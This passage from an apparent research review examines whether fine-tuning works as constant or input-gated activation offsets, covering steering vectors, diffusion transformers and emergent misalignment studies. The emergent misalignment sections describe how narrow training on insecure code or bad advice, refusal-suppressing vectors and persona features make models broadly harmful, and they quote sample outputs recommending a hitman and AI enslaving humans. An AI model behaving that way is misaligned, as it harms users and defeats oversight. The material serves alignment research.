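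Reinforcement learning can succeed with even fewer parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters. Supervised training of the same parameters on worked solutions reached only 83%. They attribute the difference to how much the model has to learn: a reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, while a worked solution makes the model learn every token, relevant or not. The 13 parameters set the mixture of fixed random matrices that training adds to the weights, so the resulting offset still depends on the input. The result therefore doesn't show that a constant offset is enough, though it does show how little reinforcement learning may need to change.

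### How a constant vector can act at the right moment

A follow-up by Sinii's group, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, explains how a vector that is present at every token can matter at only a few. Training a single vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave about half the improvement of full fine-tuning. No later layer can process this vector, so it can only raise or lower the score of each possible next token. It mainly favored the word "To", and nearly all of its effect on that word came at the first token of the answer.

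The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, produces this selectivity. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the score of "To" at every position, which multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. Where "To" had a 10% chance of being the next token, its chance rises to about 69%, but a 0.01% chance, as it might have in the middle of an equation, rises to only 0.2%. When the researchers put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

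The lack of a gate may still hurt performance. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector favored "Step" as the opening word. When the model always chose its most probable token, starting the answer with "Step" by hand worked better than adding the vector. The paper suggests that the vector also disturbed later parts of the solution, where it was no longer useful.

A vector added to an earlier layer passes through more of the network. One layer after the researchers added a vector, the shifts it caused at different tokens had cosine similarities of at least 0.8 with their average. The similarity fell in later layers, but never below 0.3. The frozen layers therefore gradually turn a constant offset into one that varies with the input.

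### Vectors switched on by a classifier

Venhoff and colleagues added an explicit gate. They compared base models with versions trained to reason at length before answering, and sorted the sentences in that reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model reason in that way.

They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer:

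1. At each token, the base model and the reasoning model both predict the next one.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activation and picks a category.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, with a strength set by a small network, and the base model writes the next token.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the accuracy gain while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, it recovered about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches the average if a fifth model, trained by both methods, is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. They acknowledge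 that a better way of finding vectors might recover more of the gain for the imitation-trained models.

When Venhoff and colleagues removed the gate by adding the vectors at random positions, recovery fell from about 77% to −8% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model. This shows that vectors trained for particular moments depend on being used at those moments. It doesn't show that reasoning needs a gate, because these vectors were not trained to work at every token. Sinii and colleagues did train vectors that way. On MATH-500, their constant vectors gave Qwen2.5-7B 92% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while the hybrid recovered 50% of the gap for the same base model. The two experiments used different prompts and different tuned models, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a constant vector can produce a large part of the gain.

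The hybrid's gate also relied on a second model, which a fine-tuned model does not have. The gate ran the reasoning model at every token and treated any disagreement with the base model as a sign that the base model needed correcting.

### Constant vectors in image generators

Image generation looks like a harder case because useful changes seem to depend on the prompt. For example, a model that gets better at writing text in pictures must produce different letters for every request. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether constant vectors could account for such improvements.

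A diffusion transformer turns random noise into an image over a series of steps (40 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, or SD3.5-M). At each step it predicts a "velocity", the direction in which to change the noisy image. The model runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the image follows the prompt more closely. It processes the image and the prompt as two streams of tokens, which exchange information through attention.

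Meral and colleagues froze the original model and added a single vector to every token in a stream after each block of layers. The vectors differ between blocks, between the two streams, between the two runs, and between early and late steps, but not between prompts or starting noises. SD3.5-M has 188 of these vectors, containing 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning. Using the same vectors in early and late steps made almost no difference.

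The researchers fitted the vectors so that the frozen model's velocity predictions matched those of a published model already tuned by reinforcement learning. The fitting did not use the reward. They then measured how much of the tuned model's reward gain the vectors recovered, and compared them with simple averages of the tuned model's activation changes:

| Base model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
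|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, trained with no penalty for drifting from the original | Human preference (PickScore) | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects, counts and colors | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
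| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

A share can exceed 100% because the fit copies velocities, and an imperfect copy can happen to score higher than the original. The last result is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 76% to 106%.

The vectors also worked on prompts that the original model usually got wrong. In the test of objects, counts and colors, Meral and colleagues selected prompts that the original model had failed with three different starting noises. With a fourth starting noise, the original model succeeded on 14.9% of these prompts. The tuned model did much better, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of its gain.

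They then trained the vectors directly by reinforcement learning, starting from zero. These vectors achieved 103.6% of the tuned model's gain for human preference and 104.6% for legible text. People who compared the images had no clear preference between those made with the vectors and those made by the tuned models. The fitted vectors therefore fell short because of how they were fitted, not because constant vectors can't match the tuned models on these two rewards.

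### Why averaged vectors can fail

On legible text, averaging recovered 21.5% of the gain and fitting recovered 94.4%, although both methods produce constant vectors. The average is the constant closest to the tuned model's activation changes. Kunda and colleagues use a least-squares argument to show this for their own averaged vectors. But the closest constant may not best reproduce the tuned model's effect on the image, because a large activation change in one direction may have no effect on later layers while a small change in another has a strong effect. Only fitting to the output accounts for this difference.

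For human preference, the average had nearly the right direction but was too short. Scaling it to the length of the fitted vectors raised its gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For legible text, the average mostly missed the useful direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that lay along the average, the rest kept 96% of the gain.

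A failed mean-difference vector is therefore weak evidence against a constant offset, which makes some of the earlier negative results less convincing. Kunda and colleagues' averaged vectors almost never made Mistral answer in analogies, and most of the models rewarded for unusual answers did not reduce to an averaged vector. A vector fitted to those models' outputs might have done better.

The tuned models' offsets still varied with the input. Meral and colleagues closed 62.5% of the difference in velocity for human preference and 30.8% for legible text by adding the average of the tuned model's changes at each block. Adding the full changes closed all of it. The variation mattered more for text, but most of the reward gain did not require it.

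### A LoRA of the same size

To test whether input dependence helps, Meral and colleagues fitted LoRAs to seven of the eight tuned models, using as many parameters as the vectors had. These LoRAs changed attention output matrices, so unlike Vakada and colleagues' query LoRA, they added gated offsets. In six models, the researchers detected no difference between the LoRA and the vectors. In the seventh, the Wan2.1 video model, the LoRA recovered 69.7% of the gain, compared with 111.9% for the vectors. On SD3.5-M, a much larger LoRA improved human preference slightly more than the vectors did (1.57 points against 1.47), so a small part of the gain may depend on more capacity or on input dependence.

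Supervised training on new subjects gave a different result. DreamBooth is a method that teaches an image generator a new person or object from a few pictures, linked to a trigger word. Meral and colleagues invented six people, trained a LoRA for each, and fitted vectors and a small LoRA to copy it. The figures give the share of the gain in facial similarity that each copy recovered:

| Fictional person | Constant vectors | LoRA's lead | LoRA of the same size |
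|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 14 points | 82% |
| 2 | 71% | 14 points | 85% |
| 3 | 73% | 8 points | 81% |
| 4 | 79% | 10 points | 89% |
| 5 | 83% | 8 points | 91% |
| 6 | 71% | 14 points | 85% |

The vectors could produce a person's general appearance, but often with somebody else's face. Four published DreamBooth models of other subjects showed the same pattern, with 73% to 95% for vectors and 94% to 100% for the small LoRA.

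Supervised training can also produce behavior that a single constant vector reproduces well, as it did in Wang and colleagues' risk-seeking models. Whether a constant vector works may depend less on the training method than on whether the original model already has what the behavior requires. Gemma 3 already represented caution and risk, and SD3.5-M could already draw letters, if unreliably, but no image generator has a representation of an invented person's face. Venhoff and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since vectors recovered more from imitation-trained models when the base model was larger and presumably already had more of the reasoning methods in the training data. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations by using both kinds of training on the same behavior.

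### From one shift to many images

Attention can turn a constant shift into a different change for each prompt. Consider one attention head and one image token with query q. The token gives a share m of its attention to the prompt and the remaining 1 − m to the image. Let t be the average value that it receives from the prompt's tokens, u the average from the image's tokens, and o the head's output. Now suppose steering adds the same vector Δk to every key in the prompt and the same vector Δc to every value there. Meral and colleagues prove that

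m′/(1 − m′) = [m/(1 − m)] exp(q·Δk/√d)

o′ − o = (m′ − m)(t − u) + m′Δc

where m′ and o′ are the new share and output, and d is the number of entries in the query.

In the first equation, the constant shift Δk changes how much the token attends to the prompt, by an amount that depends on the token's query. If m is 0.2 and the exponent is 1, the share of attention on the prompt rises to about 0.4. If the query is perpendicular to Δk, the share doesn't change. This dependence on the query acts as a gate, which the frozen network computes.

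In the second equation, the term t − u carries the prompt's content. If one prompt asks for a sign that reads "Open" and another for a sign that reads "Closed", t differs between them, so the same increase in attention adds different information to the image. The change varies in both direction and strength, so it is more flexible than a single gated offset. A constant vector that implements a backdoor works similarly, but it shifts the query instead of the keys.

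The equations assume that every key in the prompt moves by the same amount. SD3.5-M normalizes its activations before attention, so the shifts vary somewhat between tokens, and the paper gives an approximate version of the equations. The formula also assumes that attention is divided between the prompt and the image. In Wan2.1, some layers attend only to the prompt, so a constant shift in the keys changes every score equally and cancels out. As expected, adding a constant to the input of the keys alone recovered only about 1% of the reward gain. Adding a constant to the input of both keys and values recovered 95%, so later layers must be able to make a constant shift prompt-specific in other ways.

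To find how the vectors produce their effect in SD3.5-M, Meral and colleagues left them in place but made the image tokens use the original model's keys and values for the prompt. This preserved only 20.5% of the gain in legible text and 10.5% of the gain in human preference. The same replacement in the models tuned by reinforcement learning preserved 26.4% and 24.5%, respectively. Restoring what the prompt tokens received from the image instead preserved at least 84% of the gain in every case. The vectors and the full weight changes therefore both depend on what the image tokens receive from the prompt. Because the test restored keys and values together, it does not separate changes in where the image tokens attend from changes in the information they receive.

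A further test showed that the match depends on which vectors are used. In the model tuned for legible text, the researchers replaced the prompt's keys and values with those of the original model plus the text-rendering vectors. The tuned model kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with 44.0% when they used the human-preference vectors instead.

Applying the same shift for every prompt was enough to produce correct lettering on thousands of different signs. The input dependence of a trained behavior can therefore come entirely from the frozen network, without training having learned anything about individual prompts.

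### Effects outside the training reward

A constant offset should also change images that the reward was never meant to improve. The model tuned for human preference kept only 55% of the original model's color variation, and the vectors reproduced this loss, keeping 54%. Images generated from an empty prompt were also less diverse in both cases, with about 85% of the original diversity, as a constant offset predicts.

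The DreamBooth vectors are present on every prompt, including those without the new subject's trigger word. In the four published models, Meral and colleagues did not detect the vectors drawing the subject without that word any more than the DreamBooth LoRA did. The frozen network apparently gated the vectors' effect enough that the subject still appeared mostly when the prompt included the word.

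All eight tuned models in these tests learned by policy gradients, the type of reinforcement learning that samples outputs and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Meral and colleagues did not test training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, which developers also use for language models. They examined six tuned video models, but only two had clearly improved on the measured reward, so the video results depend on those two.

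The rewarded behaviors also had little need for a gate, because better lettering, more attractive pictures and correct mathematics are useful on nearly every training prompt, and training did not penalize the vectors for acting on other prompts. None of these studies trained a misaligned behavior, or one that the model had to show in one context and withhold in another.

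## Emergent misalignment: one direction or a different one for each dataset

Training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it harmful in conversations unrelated to those examples. An offset present on every prompt would explain this, and several experiments show that adding one vector can cause this behavior. But different harmful datasets do not all shift models in the same direction, and how a trained model behaves on a new prompt depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training data.

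### The original finding

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the assistant did not mention. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On eight questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. One answer recommended a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and another said that AI should enslave humans.

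The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions. The rate also depends on the model, and reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

Whether fine-tuning causes broad misalignment depends on more than the training answers. Neither models trained on secure code nor models trained to comply with harmful requests became broadly misaligned. The same insecure code had little effect when the user had asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers.

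Nadaf found a small difference of this kind in the first training step of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With or without the educational request, the code data made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely relative to aligned ones. The effect was slightly larger without the request, by about 7% of the effect that both versions shared. After 375 steps, however, the models trained without the request were not more misaligned. They gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained with it. The role of intent may therefore vary between models.

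Many later experiments use three datasets from Edward Turner and colleagues: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Models fine-tuned on these datasets can give misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. All three datasets consist of requests for advice, which matters when comparing the directions that different datasets produce.

### One vector can be enough

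Turner's group induced emergent misalignment with a rank-one LoRA on a single weight matrix. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, later did the same in Qwen2.5-14B with a single rank-one adapter. A rank-one adapter is a gated offset by construction, so these results show that one gated direction can make a model broadly misaligned. They don't show whether fine-tuning would use only one direction if more were available.

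A constant vector can also cause emergent misalignment, even if it comes from a single training example. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky trained four steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Each made the model continue a Python web server with one piece of malicious code, such as a command that deletes every file on the machine. Dunefsky then added the vectors while the model answered the eight questions from the original study. When the model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, surveillance came up in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and in none of the unsteered model's answers. The malicious-code vectors alone often caused refusals, so Dunefsky combined them with a vector that suppresses refusal, which caused much less misalignment by itself.

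The strength of the vector affected the kind of harm. One of the four vectors promoted code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. When the model was asked about ruling the world, this vector led to answers about suppressing dissent at low strength and about code and hacking at high strength. Dunefsky speculates that only the general part of the vector's meaning fits the question, until the vector becomes strong enough to override it. If so, much of the gating happens in the frozen layers.

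The four vectors had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.37 with one another. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.01, so these similarities are far above chance, but they are too low for there to be a unique misalignment direction. A fifth vector, trained to make the model answer a harmless question with "Killing all humans", had cosines of about 0.1 with the other four. As with refusal vectors, different directions may still act through the same later components.

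Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, took their vectors from fine-tuned models instead. They trained a model on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They then multiplied the averages by three and added them to the original model at selected layers, during the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer. The figures give the percentage of openly harmful requests, from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, that received a harmful and coherent answer:

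| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning did not increase harmful answers on this benchmark, but amplifying the offset it produced did. Offsets from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result depends on what the model learned in fine-tuning.

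This result is weaker evidence about emergent misalignment than it looks, because the benchmark measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse them, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on the same benchmark in their misaligned models.

The vectors also had to be much stronger than the original offset. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, vectors at their natural size produced harmful answers to 0.3% of requests. At 2.5 times that size, the rate was 37.4%, and at five times the text broke down. Even the natural size may be stronger than the original offset, because a shift in the residual stream carries over to the next layer, so adding it at several neighboring layers probably counts much of it more than once. But a fine-tuned model applies its offset throughout the answer, not only at the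 start.

The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B's harmful answers often drifted into unrequested code. They averaged 40 on a 100-point scale for such code, compared with 11 for the steered model. The averaged vectors apparently reproduced the harmfulness better than the tendency to write code, which would suggest that the two are separable parts of the offset. Steering only the first few tokens could also explain some of the difference.

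Nadaf looked for the direction in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. He ran the model on the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The main directions of the resulting activation differences overlapped heavily across four subjects, including code. Adding this shared structure to the model at increasing strengths raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

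For comparison, a model fine-tuned on harmful data had a rate of 27.7%. Removing the same structure from that model while it wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The untuned model therefore already has a representation of a reckless speaker that can cause broad misalignment, but a fine-tuned model may also produce harmful answers in other ways.

### Persona features and lost assistant features

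Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, broke the offset into parts with recognizable meanings. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The strength of each direction, or feature, depends on the activation. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o.

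The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on 44 test prompts, and steered with them to find those that caused misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less harmful. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

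This is good evidence that insecure code and bad advice produce offsets that share a component. However, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting this component almost completely suppressed misalignment from insecure code, but not from bad legal advice.

The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers at that level. The share of bad examples needed to produce misaligned answers ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. A threshold in the later layers would produce this gap, because the offset could grow without affecting the answers until it reached the threshold.

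Nine other features also caused misalignment, and their effects differed. The toxic persona feature led the model to recommend illegal acts more often but not to make more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, and training on subtly wrong advice an understatement feature. Training on insecure code activated the most distinctive combination of features.

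A single vector can be the sum of several features, so the ten features could form one gated offset if their proportions stayed fixed. The proportions differ between datasets, so different fine-tunes add different vectors. It is less clear whether they also change from prompt to prompt within one model, because the comparison averaged over prompts.

Fine-tuning also weakens features that the original model used. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up by Dupré la Tour, examined the features that lost the most activity after training on bad advice. Many relate to answering questions or giving advice. The feature that lost the most is most active at the token that opens an assistant's message, and seems to represent the default assistant persona. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with incoherent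 answers also below 1%.

Many of these features repaired misaligned models when added, but did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. The post concludes that they protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona causes it.

The two roles do not require separate gates. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers when its toxic activity minus its assistant activity exceeds 0.5:

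| Model | Toxic activity | Assistant activity | Difference | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Original, assistant feature removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned, assistant feature restored | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A single offset that raises the toxic feature and lowers the assistant feature, followed by a threshold, is enough to produce the asymmetry. An analysis of only the added features would miss the drop in the assistant feature.

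### Advice and code give different directions

The evidence for a single direction comes largely from comparing fine-tuned models. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* makes the best-known version of the claim. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that study computed mean-difference vectors from models trained on different harmful datasets and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Nadaf also found that activations shifted in nearly the same direction in models trained on the three advice datasets, with a measure of agreement of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

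Li and colleagues suspected that the agreement came from the similar format of the datasets, and repeated the comparison with more varied data. One of their additions trains a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also causes emergent misalignment. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic examples as programming tasks with the same content. These are the cosine similarities between the resulting directions, averaged over layers:

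| Model | Training datasets | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

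Whether two datasets' directions agree seems to depend more on format than on subject. Medical advice and musical taste have little in common, but their directions agree when both datasets are ordinary conversations. Format also affects how much misalignment the training causes. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

The low cosines could exaggerate the disagreement. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, caution that a direction built from misaligned and aligned answers may also encode differences in their content or style. If a model trained on insecure code tends to put code in its misaligned answers, its direction may partly represent the difference between code and prose. That difference could hide a component the models share, such as the toxic persona.

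Li and colleagues also tested the directions by ablation. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at one layer lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

The increase does not show that the insecure-code direction is unrelated to misalignment in the medical model. Ablation subtracts (h·v̂)v̂ from an activation h, where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, so when h·v̂ is negative, ablation adds some of v̂. The medical model's activations may lie on the negative side, towards aligned answers. Ablation would then push them towards misaligned answers, as adding a shared misalignment direction would. Alternatively, the direction may overlap with features that protect against misalignment, such as the assistant features. Checking the sign of h·v̂ would help to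 decide between these explanations, and ablating random directions would show how much damage any ablation does at that layer. The test covered only one medical model, so the result may not hold for other fine-tunes.

It does show that a repair for one misaligned model can make another worse. Anyone using ablation as a safeguard would need to know which direction the fine-tune added, or at least test the result.

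### Distance from the training data as a gate

The cosine comparisons concern the direction that a fine-tune adds. Li and colleagues' main experiment is more informative about when it adds that direction. They collected 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, keeping only those that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Run the untuned model on the training prompts and average its activations at the last token of each. This average is the training centroid.
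2. Run the untuned model on each test prompt and measure the distance from the centroid, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. Have the fine-tuned model answer the test prompts, and have GPT-5.4 score each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 100.
4. Sort the prompts by distance, divide them into groups of at most 20, and compare each group's average harmfulness with its distance.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, harmfulness fell as distance grew, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that each group was less harmful than all the groups closer than it. Before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07.

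The sum over training examples predicts this pattern. If every example pushes in the same direction with equal weight, the gate is proportional to x̄·x, where x is the new input and x̄ is the average training input. Transformers normalize the input to each part of a layer, so most of the variation in this product should come from the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, not from their lengths. Li and colleagues' distance is therefore close to a measurement of the predicted gate, and computing it requires only the untuned model and the training prompts.

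A result in Gemma-3-27B is also consistent with this explanation. The correlation for insecure code changed sign when Li and colleagues measured straight-line distance instead of the angle. Gemma's activations vary widely in length, so straight-line distance mostly reflected length, which normalization largely removes before the weights act.

Other evidence supports this. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers that a model with an "evil" system prompt had generated. The fine-tuned model gave the most misaligned answers when questions were structured like the training prompts. Asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template also made misalignment more frequent, and revealed it in some models that had seemed unaffected.

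The correlation of −0.73 overstates how precise the prediction is. Averaging up to 20 prompts removes much of the noise, so distance predicts less well for any single prompt. Li and colleagues also report the best layer for each model, although the pattern holds at many layers. They measured harmful answers rather than the offset itself, and a ranking cannot show whether the offset declines steadily with distance or drops suddenly at some point.

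In Gemma, the gate may vary little. The cosines between the test prompts and the insecure-code centroid all lay between 0.95 and 0.99, so a gate proportional to the cosine would be only about 4% weaker on the most distant prompt than on the nearest. The offset would then be almost constant, and later layers would have to turn small differences in its strength into large differences in behavior. The true variation may be larger, because normalization in a transformer also rescales individual dimensions, which can spread the angles out.

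The correlation with distance could also reflect how open-ended the prompts are. In the three advice datasets, prompts near the centroid tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful, so a constant offset might produce the same correlation. This explanation does not work for insecure code, where open-endedness and distance had no strong relationship.

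To test whether some prompts simply invite more harm from any badly behaved model, Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with untuned models that they made harmful by prompting. One method was a system prompt telling the model to be evil, and the other was a set of eight harmful example answers. This comparison used 2,000 unfiltered prompts. The first four columns of figures give the correlation between distance and harmfulness:

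| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | 27.7 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | 49.9 |
| Eight harmful examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning gave a consistently negative correlation. But in Olmo, the evil system prompt gave an equally strong negative correlation, so the distance pattern in that model is not specific to fine-tuning.

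Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. Their results count against a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but they are compatible with a gated offset, which here would be a persona direction whose strength depends on the prompt. The persona features describe what fine-tuning adds, and the prompt's distance from the training data helps predict how much it adds.

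### Where distance fails

The distance measure works much less well for small changes to a prompt. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the original study's eight questions by adding random tokens to the end. The added tokens hardly changed the meaning but considerably changed the misaligned models' behavior. For a given question, the gap in average harmfulness between versions was 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. They also tested 100 paraphrases of the questions.

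They compared three predictors: distance from the centroid, the mean-difference misalignment direction, and a new direction that they fitted to the data. To find the new one, they took the untuned model's activations for the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts, subtracted the training centroid, and used regression to find the direction that best predicted how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. A good distance measure should have a strongly negative correlation with harmfulness, and a good direction a strongly positive one:

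| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Mean-difference direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Added tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
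| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

These results rule out the simplest version of the gate, in which every training example counts equally and pushes in the same direction, but not a linear gate *a*·*x*, in which *a* is a weighted average of the training inputs. The centroid is a good substitute for *a* only if the weights are nearly equal. The fitted direction can be seen as an estimate of *a* from the model's behavior.

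This would also explain why the mean-difference direction is an unreliable predictor here. It estimates the direction a layer adds, which doesn't have to resemble the inputs that trigger that addition.

However, researchers need the fine-tuned model's answers to find the fitted direction, whereas they can compute distance before training. The direction could reflect both the gate and what later layers do with an offset. Correlations of 0.33 to 0.42 on paraphrases also leave most of the variation unexplained, even after averaging. Some of that variation may come from attention, since paraphrasing changes the tokens the model can attend to.

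### Shared heads, answer length and LoRA rank

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether different misaligned models also use the same attention heads. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the medical, financial and sports datasets. For each copy, they moved the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this shifted a later activation towards the copy's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

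They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model. The figures give the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Five heads therefore account for much of the misalignment in the financial and sports models. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another restored 59% to 119% of their effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred.

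This strengthens the case for a common mechanism among models trained on advice, but the study did not include a model trained on insecure code, where the directions disagree. The replacement test also used only nine prompts. Because it replaced each head's whole output, it cannot rule out rerouting, in which a head attends to different tokens rather than carrying different information from the same tokens.

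Rao and colleagues raise a different concern, about how easily misalignment can be reversed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reduced misalignment from insecure code to nearly zero with 120 examples of secure code. A similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. If harmful training adds a shared offset, good examples from almost any subject could cancel it, so these results appeared to support a single direction.

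Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, further bad advice could make the model misaligned again, so the first result was largely an artifact of answer length.

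The artifact affects claims about realignment more than the claim that emergent misalignment exists, because the misalignment appeared after the first round of bad advice regardless. It also suggests a general weakness in comparing good and bad training data. If the two differ in length as well as harmfulness, the offsets they produce will reflect both differences.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested whether LoRA itself makes broad misalignment more likely. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) proposes that a LoRA with few directions (a low rank) cannot learn the details of writing insecure code, so it amplifies a misaligned persona that the model already has. A higher-rank LoRA could learn the narrow task instead. If so, misalignment should peak at an intermediate rank, because the lowest-rank LoRAs would learn very little.

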